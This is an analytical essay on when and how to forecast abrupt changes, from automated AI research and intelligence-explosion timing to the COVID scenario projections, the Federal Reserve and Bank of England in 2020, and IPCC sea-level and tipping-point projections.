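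Success on month-long projects would be a useful trigger for the superforecasters, since it more than doubles their probability of the speed-up. It would not be useful for the AI forecasters, perhaps because they already expected it or thought other obstacles mattered more. They responded more strongly to the condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought the speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

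The superforecasters and AI forecasters agreed on the trigger but not on its consequences. The researchers also asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every such event, and the AI forecasters' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained, partly because the AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split.

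The medians are only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027, so the 20% and 8% also shouldn't be reused as the chance of a speed-up over the next three years.

### How scenarios fared during COVID-19

The dates for most of these AI branches have not arrived yet, but the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offers a test with known outcomes. It was a companion to the Forecast Hub, which had trouble forecasting cases even a few weeks ahead. The Scenario Hub projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under stated assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

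A projection can fail because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about what would happen under it. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these errors. They compared the scenario assumptions with later data, then judged the models mainly on the scenarios and weeks for which those assumptions were closest to reality.

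The assumptions often held up at first. For 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the researchers could check, the real value fell between the two levels for most of the period or at the date specified. But unanticipated variants invalidated 7 of the 14 published rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. The organisers cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had arrived.

One can estimate a hazard rate from this record by dividing the number of breaks by the time in which they could have happened. The published rounds covered 400 weeks of projections, of which 79 came after a break. Seven breaks in the other 321 weeks is a rate of 0.022 a week, or a 43% chance of a break within six months. This estimate is rough because the rounds overlapped and the seven breaks came from only three variants (Alpha, Delta and Omicron).

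The projections also had large errors within scenarios. Even in the most realistic scenarios, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained only about 79% of outcomes, and the typical individual model's contained around 40%. The combined projection averaged the models' probability distributions after trimming the extremes, which makes it a mixture across models instead of across scenarios. Averaging preserved the disagreement between models and so widened the intervals, which helped because the models were overconfident. Karger and colleagues point out that averaging well-calibrated distributions makes the result less calibrated.

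The Delta wave shows that a correct scenario isn't enough to produce an accurate projection. Two rounds included roughly the right range for how easily Delta spread, but their projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low. For the first Omicron wave, the assumptions and projections were both good.

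The projections were still useful. Their weighted interval score for cases was 46% better than that of a simple forecast that cases would stay at their current level. It was 48% worse than the score of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those could use much more recent data. Like the shorter forecasts, the projections were poor at predicting rises. When cases, admissions or deaths were increasing, the central projection showed an increase only 24% of the time.

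These comparisons may make the scenarios look better than they were, because Howerton and colleagues chose the most realistic ones after seeing what happened. A reader in 2021 had four projections and no probabilities for choosing between them. Even with hindsight, the projections from the most realistic scenarios scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so a model with less accurate assumptions sometimes came closer by luck.

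After the first Omicron wave, the organisers included a possible new variant in every round, and the last round the researchers evaluated specified broad categories of variant instead of particular variants. None of these rounds was overturned, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a branch for a break they can't describe in detail. However, a hypothetical variant is harder to contradict, and the researchers couldn't check whether the assumed levels of immune escape were right.

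### Are the probabilities invented?

A critic could still object that nobody knows the probability of automated AI research before 2029. The historical rates describe other technologies, experts disagree, and a figure such as 25% may look more scientific than it is.

One response is to publish the branches without probabilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did this with four scenarios, included by Bengio and colleagues, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Climate scientists have done something similar with storylines of ice-sheet collapse. Such scenarios can help people test a plan against several futures, but they don't show how much to spend on preparing for each, and nobody can give the set a log score.

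The other ways of handling the far end of a forecast also imply a probability. Planning around a no-break forecast treats the chance of a break as zero. In the three-year example, that forecast gives growth of more than 1,000-fold about one chance in 3.5 million, which is a much bolder claim than 25%. A wide interval also implies a probability for outcomes that large, though readers would have to calculate it. A forecaster who waits a year accepts a chance that the break will come first, about 9% at the example's hazard rate.

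This is a good reply to the claim that branches introduce a guess where there was none, but it doesn't show that 25% is a good guess. The forecaster should explain where the figure came from and show how much the answer depends on it. In the example, the chance of growth above 1,000-fold is 8% if the probability of a break is 10%, 21% if it is 25%, and 50% if it is 60%. Readers who disagree with the forecaster's probability can put in their own and keep the rest of the forecast.

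The probability should also change as time passes. If a year goes by without a break and the hazard rate stays the same, the chance of a break by the original date falls from 25% to 17%. If evidence emerges during the year that AI systems are taking over more of the research, the hazard rate should go up. Forecasters who record these revisions for this and other triggers will eventually have enough resolved cases to check whether events they gave a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

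## Deferring the forecast until more is known

A forecaster who can't settle on a probability for automated AI research may want to wait for better evidence. They could, for example, promise to publish a forecast of task length in late 2029 by the end of January 2028, once METR has measured the best systems of 2027. Readers then know what evidence the forecaster is waiting for and when to expect the forecast, and they can check whether the forecaster kept the promise.

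A forecaster who says only "It is too early to say" may be honest, but is refusing to forecast rather than deferring the forecast. Without a date or condition for returning to the question, the delay can last indefinitely. Kokotajlo's sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", for instance, took almost four years.

A forecaster can also wait for an event, such as AI systems succeeding at month-long projects. The wait needs a final date as well, because the event may never happen or may happen too late for the forecast to be useful.

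### When waiting pays

Waiting pays if readers can expect to gain more from better information than they lose by acting later. Let *L*₀ be the expected loss from the best decision they could make today. Let *L*₁ be the expected loss if they had the new evidence and the delay did no harm, and let *D* be the expected cost of the delay. They should wait if

*L*₀ − *L*₁ > *D*

Suppose a government can prepare for automated AI research at a cost of 10 units. If the change comes and the government hasn't prepared, the damage is 50 units. As in the earlier example with branches, the change has a 25% chance of coming within three years, at a constant hazard rate. For simplicity, we assume the government ignores anything later. Preparing today costs 10 and never preparing costs 12.5 on average, so *L*₀ is 10.

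Now suppose that conclusive evidence will arrive in a year. With that evidence, the government would pay 10 only if the change was coming, so *L*₁ is 2.5 and the evidence is worth 7.5. But there is a 9% chance that the change comes during that year, which would cost the government 50 instead of 10. That makes *D* about 3.7, which is less than 7.5, so the government should wait.

The answer depends on the hazard rate and on how good the evidence will be:

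| Average cost | 25% chance within three years | 60% chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year for conclusive evidence | 6.2 | 20.7 |
| Wait a year for 80% reliable evidence | 8.9 | 23.4 |
| Wait a year for 70% reliable evidence | 10.3 | 24.7 |

Here, 80% reliable evidence gives a warning before 80% of future changes, and a false alarm in 20% of cases when no change is coming. The last column uses the forecaster who puts a 60% probability on automated AI research before 2029. At that hazard rate, the government should prepare now even if the evidence would be conclusive, because there is a 37% chance that the change comes before the evidence. The evidence is also worth less, since the government would probably have to prepare anyway.

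This rule is about when readers should delay a decision, not when a forecaster should withhold a forecast. The forecaster could publish a rough figure today, revise it in a year, and leave readers to decide whether to wait. Readers who understand how rough the figure is can't expect to do worse by having it. So a forecaster needs some further reason to withhold it, for instance that readers may trust it too much or that the forecaster may find it hard to abandon once it is published.

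### The Federal Reserve in 2020

Every three months, policymakers at the US Federal Reserve publish their individual projections for economic growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. On 13 March 2020, Dunsmuir (2020) reported in the Reuters article *Fed's economic forecasts to give window into extent of coronavirus fears* that the next set was expected the following week. Two days later, the policymakers held an emergency meeting in place of the scheduled one and submitted no projections.

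The chair, Jerome Powell, did tell reporters that evening that the second quarter would probably be weak, according to the transcript in EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell’s March 15, 2020 Press Conference* (2020). The size and duration of the effects would depend on the spread of the virus, which he called "unknowable".

The next projections were due in June, but investingLive's *Fed Bullard an interview to MNI* reported that one policymaker, James Bullard, had said the Fed might skip those too.

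Fed staff continued to forecast internally. They had already downgraded their near-term forecast in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), dated 6 March. At the emergency meeting they presented two scenarios. In one, activity began to rebound in the second half of the year. In the other, the economy entered a recession and the recovery was not materially under way until 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) for that day, released to the public on 8 April, describe both scenarios but give no probability for either.

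The Fed's policymakers cut interest rates by a full percentage point, to nearly zero, without waiting for a better forecast. Most of them cited the extreme uncertainty as a reason to respond forcefully. A few preferred to cut by half a point, which would have left some room for a later cut, and wait until they were surer that lower rates would reach households and businesses. Their argument for waiting was reasonable, because the Fed could use that room only once, but the majority thought the risks of a severe downturn called for the larger cut.

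By June, policymakers had three more months of data. Guida (2020), in *Fed's Powell walks tightrope as economy faces new uncertainty*, reported that unemployment had unexpectedly fallen in May. The Fed resumed its projections that month, in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) for 9–10 June. One can now compare them with the growth figures in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Projections materials, accessible version* (2025):

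| US GDP growth, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Three years combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median projection, December 2019 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Median projection, June 2020 | −6.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Lowest and highest, June 2020 | −10.0% to −4.2% | −1.0% to 7.0% | 2.0% to 6.0% | – |
| Actual | −1.0% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

In two of the three years, growth fell outside the full range of policymakers' projections. The Fed also published the typical error of past forecasts, and a range extending that far on either side of a projection should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. For 2020 the typical error was 1.3 percentage points, and the June median projection missed by 5.5. For the first time since these projections began in 2007, all the policymakers had rated uncertainty as higher than the 20-year average, but the published ranges didn't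 show how much wider the policymakers thought they should be.

The December projections, which took no account of the pandemic, were closer than the delayed ones for 2020, for 2022 and for the three years combined. This was largely luck, because the collapse and the rebound canceled out, and the December figures would have been useless for planning for the spring of 2020. Still, waiting three months did not make the annual growth forecasts reliably more accurate. Policymakers had learned how deep the collapse was, but not how fast the recovery would be. The milder of the staff's March scenarios seems to have been closer to what happened, since GDP ended the year only 1% down.

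Deferring a forecast helps only if the relevant evidence will arrive before the deferral ends. Waiting until June did not improve the inflation forecast either. The highest individual projection for any of the three years was 2.2%, and no policymaker thought the risks were mainly on the upside. Inflation then rose sharply in 2021. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) suggests that the policymakers' decision later in 2020 to concentrate on jobs may have contributed to their slow response.

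In March 2026, the Fed faced a similar choice and published its projections. Conflict in the Middle East had raised oil prices, and in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference* (2026), Powell said several policymakers had thought this would be a good set to skip. "You've got to write something down," he told reporters, while stressing that nobody knew how large the effects would be. He also said policymakers would be reluctant to move far from their previous figures when the direction was so unclear. The median projections for interest rates were the same as in December. The projections came out on time, but some of them may have contained little new information.

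### The Bank of England's scenario

In May 2020, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee took a middle course, replacing its usual forecasts with an "illustrative scenario", according to the Resolution Foundation's *Optimism in a time of coronavirus* (2020). The Bank also left out its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes widening with the forecast horizon. It had not done so since introducing the charts in the 1990s, according to Schroders' *BoE holds steady but further easing looks likely*.

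The scenario assumed that the government would phase out social distancing between June and September, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of sharpest recession on record* reported, and that people would remain somewhat cautious afterwards. In the scenario in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2020), GDP fell by 3% in the first quarter and another 25% in the second, and unemployment rose to 9%. City A.M.'s *Bank of England* put the fall in GDP for 2020 as a whole at 14%, followed by a sharp rebound.

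The Bank of England's scenario gave readers much more to work with than publishing nothing would have. The Bank's financial stability committee used it to check whether banks could absorb their losses, and judged that they had more than enough capital. But the Bank also said that the risks were on the downside, so the scenario wasn't a central forecast. Davies (2020), in *Bank of England's V-shaped scenario differs from the Fed's view*, argued that an unbiased projection would have been considerably worse. Because the Bank gave no probabilities, readers couldn't tell how much worse it thought things might get, or how reassuring the check on the banks was.

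UK GDP fell by about 10% in 2020, and unemployment never rose much above 5%. The economy did better than in the scenario, even though England went back into lockdown in November, contrary to the scenario's assumption about social distancing. The scenario is hard to call a success or a failure, because the Bank had described what might happen under conditions that didn't occur.

### The freedom to choose when to forecast

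Both central banks had to make decisions on particular dates. A forecaster who can choose when to issue a forecast has a much easier task, and a mathematical result shows how much easier.

Suppose a forecaster watches a sequence of *n* wet and dry days and must make a single prediction of the share of wet days over the period that immediately follows the prediction. The forecaster chooses when to predict and how long the period is. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) credits Drucker (2013) with introducing this problem and showing that the forecaster can keep the expected squared error below a constant divided by log *n*. Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, and extended the result to other statistics. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the weather, except that the forecast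 doesn't affect it.

A simple method shows why this works. Take 1,024 days, and pick a block length at random from 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. Pick one block of that length at random, watch its first half, and predict that the second half will have the same share of wet days. If the two halves have shares *a* and *b*, the squared error is (*a* − *b*)², and

(*a*² + *b*²)/2 − ((*a* + *b*)/2)² = (*a* − *b*)²/4

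The left side is the variance lost by replacing the two halves with their average. Each time the block length doubles, the variance between blocks falls by a quarter of the average squared error at that length. The variance for single days is at most ¼, because each day is either 0 or 1, and it can't fall below zero. The average squared errors at the ten block lengths therefore add up to at most 1, so a randomly chosen length has an expected squared error of at most 1/10. For *n* days, the limit is 1/log₂ *n*.

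A squared error of 0.1 is only a modest improvement on always predicting 50%, which never gives a squared error above 0.25. To guarantee a typical error of ten percentage points, this method would need 2¹⁰⁰ days.

The forecaster's freedom also has a drawback for the reader. Suppose 512 dry days are followed by 512 wet ones. The method has a one in ten chance of picking the full 1,024 days, in which case its prediction is completely wrong. Otherwise its prediction is perfect, but it covers a period entirely before or entirely after the change. The guarantee doesn't help a reader who needs to know on day 512 what the next 512 days will be like, and the past 512 days give no hint of rain.

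A good record is weak evidence of skill if the forecaster chose which questions to answer, so the evaluator should also count the skipped questions. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* mentions related research in which forecasters may abstain but are penalized each time, much as they would be if the evaluator scored the reference forecast in place of each missing one.

### Waiting for signs of an intelligence explosion

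If AI speeds up AI research, the time available to respond may shrink as the evidence improves. Li and colleagues study this with a random version of the growth model in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. Improvements arrive one by one, and each multiplies software capability by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is exponentially distributed and gets shorter on average as capability rises.

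In the main example, each improvement doubles capability, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. Each later doubling takes on average 2^(−0.39), or 0.763, times as long as the one before. These times add up to 19 months, the figure given earlier for how long capability takes to become infinite (the model's "blow-up").

Let *q* = 0.763 and let *m* be the average wait for the next doubling. The expected time left is *m*/(1 − *q*), or 4.22*m*. The variance of an exponential wait is the square of its mean, so the total variance is *m*²/(1 − *q*²). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

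√((1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)) = 0.37

The current doubling time *m* cancels out, so the relative uncertainty is the same however close the blow-up is. At the start, the 90% range for the time left is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once the doubling time has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. A forecaster who waits can predict the date more precisely, but readers have proportionally less time to use the forecast.

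Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability. There is a 5% chance that the time left is less than 2.148*m*, so preparation has to start while *m* is at least 12/2.148 = 5.59 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet the 95% standard. Someone who starts immediately has an 86% chance of being ready. If the same process had been running earlier, the previous doubling would have taken 5.9 months on average, and that would have been the last chance to start in time. At 4.5 months, only a response that takes less than about 9.7 months meets the standard.

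How long would an observer have to wait to be sure that progress was accelerating? Li and colleagues consider a test that distinguishes steady exponential growth from acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer records how long each improvement takes and decides once, after a fixed number of them. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the *k*th wait contributes evidence roughly in proportion to (*k*ℓ)², and the total grows with ℓ²*n*³. The number of improvements required is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small ℓ, their formula is

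*n* ≈ (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

With doublings, ℓ is 0.27 and *n* comes to 7.6, or about eight doublings. These take 16.8 of the 19.0 months on average. In the exact calculation, the error rate is still 6.4% after eight doublings and falls below 5% only after nine. Nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, leaving 1.7 months. By then capability has grown 512-fold, and the next doubling would take about twelve days.

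The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

| Growth per improvement | Average months to blow-up | Chance of blow-up within 12 months | Improvements needed | Average months until the test | Months left afterwards (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | almost zero | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 17.0 | 0.7% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 14% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
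| Tenfold | 25.2 | 20% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

A forecaster who waits for a clear signal will still have most of the time left if progress comes in many small steps that someone can count, but hardly any if it comes in a few large ones. A company that can see each internal improvement might therefore detect an acceleration much earlier than outsiders who see only new models.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the observer knows the original pace, exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first improvement. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that someone who didn't know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the doubling example that would be around 14, leaving about two weeks. Real records are also messier, as Epoch AI's comparison of fitted curves showed.

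Waiting could still help by showing whether a blow-up was coming. The model blows up only if the returns to extra research effort outweigh the rate at which improvements get harder to find. In an illustration that Li and colleagues base on another group's estimate of this balance, the chance that this condition holds is 74%. If it does, the median wait for the blow-up is 17.3 months in the version without random timing, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years. Evidence that settled the question would be very valuable, but in the doubling example, clear evidence takes most of the available time to collect.

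Li and colleagues warn that none of these numbers is a forecast of AI development. The model assumes that improvements are independent and always positive, and that the strength of the feedback never changes. It leaves out limits on computing power and data, and the size of an improvement has no direct real-world counterpart. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shouldn't go into the lead-time formula, because it measures task length instead of software capability. The example is more useful for showing that a trigger can come too late even when it works as intended.

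### When a deferral hides a missed deadline

The most important date in a deferral is the last one on which readers could still act. If they wait *w* years for the forecast and their response takes another *r* years, the hazard-rate formula gives the chance that the change comes before they are ready:

1 − e^(−*h*(*w* + *r*))

For the forecaster who gave the 60% probability, a twelve-month programme that starts today has a 37% chance of being too late. If the government waits for the measurements at the end of 2027, that chance rises to about 61%. To keep the chance below 5%, the wait and the programme together would have to take less than six weeks.

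This forecaster can't make the twelve-month programme viable by waiting for better evidence, and calling the wait caution would be misleading. They should say that the deadline for a safe start has passed, which would at least encourage people to look for quicker responses. At the lower hazard rate, a 25% chance in three years, the wait and the response could together take just over six months. A two-month deferral before a four-month programme would then be reasonable, provided useful evidence was likely to arrive in that time.

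Deferring a forecast seems sound when the evidence should arrive by a stated date, could change what readers do, and leaves them time to act. In the meantime, the forecaster should give them something to use, such as a rough probability that the regime will change. If the forecaster keeps moving the date, or waits for proof that will come only once a response is useless, readers should treat the deferral as a decision not to prepare. Scientists who look for early-warning signals of climate tipping points also have to worry that proof will come too late.

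A fixed date can also become too late when progress is speeding up. Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead. For example, a government might decide to begin a twelve-month programme as soon as the doubling time of some agreed measure falls below six months. Faster progress would then bring the decision forward, which would not happen if the government had promised to reconsider in January 2028.

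## How climate science projected past possible tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra push moves a system from one stable state into another. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* applies this definition to the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, and helps keep western Europe mild. In its other stable state, the circulation has stopped.

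Ice sheets may also have tipping points. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) trace this concern to John Mercer's 1978 warning about the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Most of that ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and it depends on floating ice shelves that warming could destroy. Climate scientists have therefore spent decades projecting past a possible tipping point that they could describe but had never observed.

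A toy model shows why a gradual trend gives so little warning. Let *x* be the strength of the circulation and *m* the margin left before the threshold, and suppose *x* changes at the rate *m* − *x*². While *m* is positive, the strength settles at √*m*. If warming cuts the margin from 1 to 0.5, the strength falls from 1 to 0.71. A straight line through those two points stays within about 2% of the model's strength between them. It predicts that the strength will be 0.41 when the margin runs out and will keep declining slowly after that. In the model, the strength has fallen to zero by then and the steady state disappears, so the circulation collapses.

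### The sea-level range that left out faster ice flow

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Between 1990 and 2021 its authors handled the possible collapse of ice sheets in several different ways, which Kopp and colleagues document with quotations from each report:

| IPCC report | Rapid ice loss this century | Place in the projections |
|---|---|---|
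| 1990 | Unlikely | Left out |
| 1995 | Low likelihood, but hard to quantify | Left out |
| 2001 | Very unlikely | Left out |
| 2007 | Likelihood could not be assessed | Left out, with an illustrative figure given separately |
| 2013 | Could add up to several tenths of a metre | In a note beside the range |
| 2021 | Could add more than a metre under high emissions | A separate low-confidence curve |

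The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, based on the lowest and highest values from six ranges, one for each emissions scenario. The ranges exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", according to the table heading reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists.

The IPCC (2007) included the recent acceleration in ice flow in its sea level projections and assumed that it would persist unchanged, which added about 3.5 cm over 110 years. It left out only further acceleration, because models of some of the key processes did not yet exist. If the flow increased in proportion to global temperature, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 m to the upper limit. The IPCC published that figure separately and said it could not assess the figure's likelihood.

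The 2007 range was in effect a truncated forecast, conditional on no further acceleration, and it came with no probability that this condition would hold. Some readers took it as good news or misunderstood it. Within weeks, RealClimate was correcting several incorrect accounts, one of which used a figure of 17 inches (43 cm). But the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* included both the caveat and the adjusted upper limits of 0.48 to 0.79 m. In 2009, British scientists went further and built a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning.

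Kopp and colleagues report that experts disagreed at the time. Some thought it courageous to refuse to give a likely range that the science couldn't support, while others thought that leaving out only some of the ice processes would confuse people. Both views seem right. Refusing to guess was honest, but the table still contained a number that looked like an upper limit. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned around that number alone, though they don't show how many did.

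According to *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), the IPCC's 2007 report omitted a projection for West Antarctica partly because new observations had made its authors less certain than their predecessors. The way the IPCC selected authors and grouped them into writing teams also contributed, and it became too difficult for them to agree on a range of possible futures. Readers who saw only that the projection was missing couldn't tell how much of the omission was due to scientific uncertainty and how much to the way the IPCC organized its authors.

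### From a note to a dashed curve

The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range for sea-level rise that was wider than the model results alone implied. It took the range that held the middle 90% of model results and gave it only about a 66% chance of containing the outcome. For a normal distribution, this is the same as multiplying the standard deviation by about 1.7. The report added that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise substantially above this range, but probably by no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

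Kopp and colleagues checked how five later regional assessments used these figures without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the likely range as a 90% range, and one used the IPCC's official definition of "likely", which is at least 66%. None used the intended meaning, which was about 66%. A planner who assumes 90% coverage will put the chance of a rise above the range at about 5% instead of the intended 17% or so, which cancels the widening of the uncertainty.

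The IPCC's note was little more effective. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the note as a reason. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that a caveat in words can get lost when someone else reuses the numbers.

The IPCC's 2021 report included possible ice-sheet collapse in its main figures and tables. Its likely range for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was about 0.6 to 1.0 m. A dashed curve above that range showed a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which the rise approached 2 m.

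The curve was based on four probability distributions, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two came from large sets of ice-sheet models, and the authors had medium confidence in those. The third used a single model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse, and the fourth used a survey of experts. The authors combined the four without weighting them, using a "p-box" that marks the lowest and highest value any of the distributions gives for each percentile. If one distribution has a 17th–83rd percentile range of 0.6 to 0.9 m and another has 0.7 to 1.6 m, the p-box range is 0.6 to 1.6 m, and each distribution gives at least a 66% chance of an outcome in that range.

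Every weighted mixture of the distributions also lies inside the box, so publishing a p-box amounts to publishing the branches without assigning them probabilities. This was reasonable because there was little evidence about cliff collapse and little agreement. But the box can hide how far apart the branches are. For the year 2300 under very high emissions, the model with cliff collapse gave 9.5 to 16.2 m, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 m. A single range from 1.7 to 16.2 m would include a gap of about three metres to which none of the methods assigned much probability.

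The dashed curve shows the 83rd percentile of projections that include the uncertain ice processes, according to the IPCC data page for the figure, so it is not a worst case. Even the most pessimistic of the underlying distributions gives about a one in six chance of a larger rise. But the curve assumes very high emissions, which Kopp and colleagues consider unlikely. Under low emissions, the same ice processes added relatively little to the projected rise.

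Planners can make some use of a scenario that has no probability attached. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile of projected sea-level rise for projects that could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario with no stated probability for those that could tolerate almost none. That scenario came from a US government estimate that the maximum plausible rise by 2100 was 2.5 m, which a federal task force later cut to 2.0 m because of the IPCC's 2021 report. This approach works for a hospital or a power station, where flooding would do so much damage that the exact probability hardly matters, but a town can't use it to decide whether an extra half metre of sea wall is worth the money.

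Kopp and several co-authors helped write the 2021 report, so their favourable view of its approach is not independent. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether regional assessment teams will interpret the new figures correctly.

### What the experts added

The survey in the 2021 report came from *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). At two workshops in 2018, 22 experts estimated how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would lose if the world warmed by 2 °C or 5 °C. They also answered questions from their field to which the organisers knew the answers. The organisers tested whether each expert's stated probabilities were consistent with those answers, and gave no weight to anyone who failed at the 1% level. Only eight of the 22 received any weight.

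Adding other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water, gave these totals for 2100, compared with 2000:

| Warming by 2100 | Median | 17–83% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm |
| 5 °C | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm |

The 2007 report's highest figure, 59 cm for its highest-emissions scenario, is below the bottom of the experts' 90% range for 5 °C. The dates and temperatures don't match exactly, and this compares two forecasts, not a forecast with an outcome. Still, the gap gives an idea of how much the omitted processes could matter.

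The upper tail has a different cause from the middle of the distribution. At 5 °C of warming, Greenland accounts for about half of the average ice loss and West Antarctica for 40%. In the worst tenth of cases, Greenland's share falls to 31%, while West Antarctica's rises to 49% and East Antarctica's from 9% to 20%. Bamber and colleagues attribute this shift to rapid, self-reinforcing ice loss. The experts' 95th percentile is 127 cm above the median and their 5th percentile is only 49 cm below it, so a forecast with equal margins on both sides of the median would misrepresent their uncertainty.

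More research made the experts less certain. In a similar survey in 2012, they gave a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm for the ice sheets' contribution at 3.5 °C. By 2018, the closest comparable ranges were −5 to 73 cm at 2 °C and −1 to 170 cm at 5 °C. Researchers call this "negative learning". Waiting those six years would not have given planners a narrower range, but the wider one probably reflected the real uncertainty better, because scientists had discovered new ways the ice sheets could collapse.

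Good answers to the test questions don't establish that the eight experts were calibrated about ice-sheet collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, a 2018 paper, points out that expert judgement is hard to calibrate on something that no one has observed and that depends on poorly understood processes. The test is more useful for ruling experts out. If 14 of 22 specialists failed on questions with known answers, an untested panel deserves some suspicion.

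*Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) describes the last warm period between ice ages, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago. Global temperatures were 0.5 to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, and the sea was probably several metres higher than it is now. This makes a large eventual rise in sea level plausible even at today's temperatures, but because the period lasted 13,000 years, it doesn't show how much of that rise could happen by 2100.

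ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 review, reports that ice-sheet models still can't capture some processes adequately and may underestimate sea-level rise. The review suggests that planning for at least one metre this century may be necessary, and recommends that the IPCC keep showing extreme outcomes in its next report. ICCI campaigns for the protection of ice and snow, so it has an interest in emphasising the upper end, but the one-metre figure is well within Bamber and colleagues' range even for 2 °C of warming.

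### How the early projections turned out

Satellites have measured sea level for more than thirty years, long enough to check the sea-level projections in the IPCC's second report, from 1996. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by Törnqvist, Dangendorf and colleagues. The IPCC's most likely figure for the following thirty years was a rise of almost 8 cm, and the actual rise was 9 cm.

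The projection also seems to have beaten a simple forecast that the initial rate of rise would continue. The rate roughly doubled over the period, so a total rise of 9 cm implies that it went from about 2 mm a year to about 4 mm. At the initial rate, the total would have been 6 cm.

The 1996 projection of total sea-level rise was too low by only about 1 cm, but its estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was too low by more than 2 cm. Its estimates of the other contributions must therefore have been too high by roughly 1 cm combined, which partly cancelled the ice-sheet error. The errors won't necessarily cancel over a longer period, because ice loss can accelerate far more than the other sources. An evaluator who checked only the total would have missed the error in the ice-sheet estimate, the component that matters most for 2100.

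A later set of projections has also done well. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered out most of the natural variability and found that regional projections agreed with satellite measurements within the 90% interval over 96% of the ocean's area. These projections tended to overestimate the contribution from melting ice and other added water. Neighbouring parts of the ocean rise and fall together, so the 96% represents far fewer independent tests of the interval's coverage than the area suggests.

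Neither comparison includes the collapse of an ice sheet. Both support the IPCC's projections of gradual change over fifteen to thirty years, though the 1996 comparison also gives reason for caution about the ice component. The record so far would look much the same even if the 2021 storyline were far too high or too low.

### Putting a date on the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Some researchers have tried to forecast when a tipping point will arrive. Many rely on early-warning signals, which are changes in a system's small fluctuations as it loses stability.

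The toy model shows how these work. If a disturbance *d* pushes the strength away from its steady value √*m*, the rate of change becomes

*m* − (√*m* + *d*)² = −2√*m* *d* − *d*²

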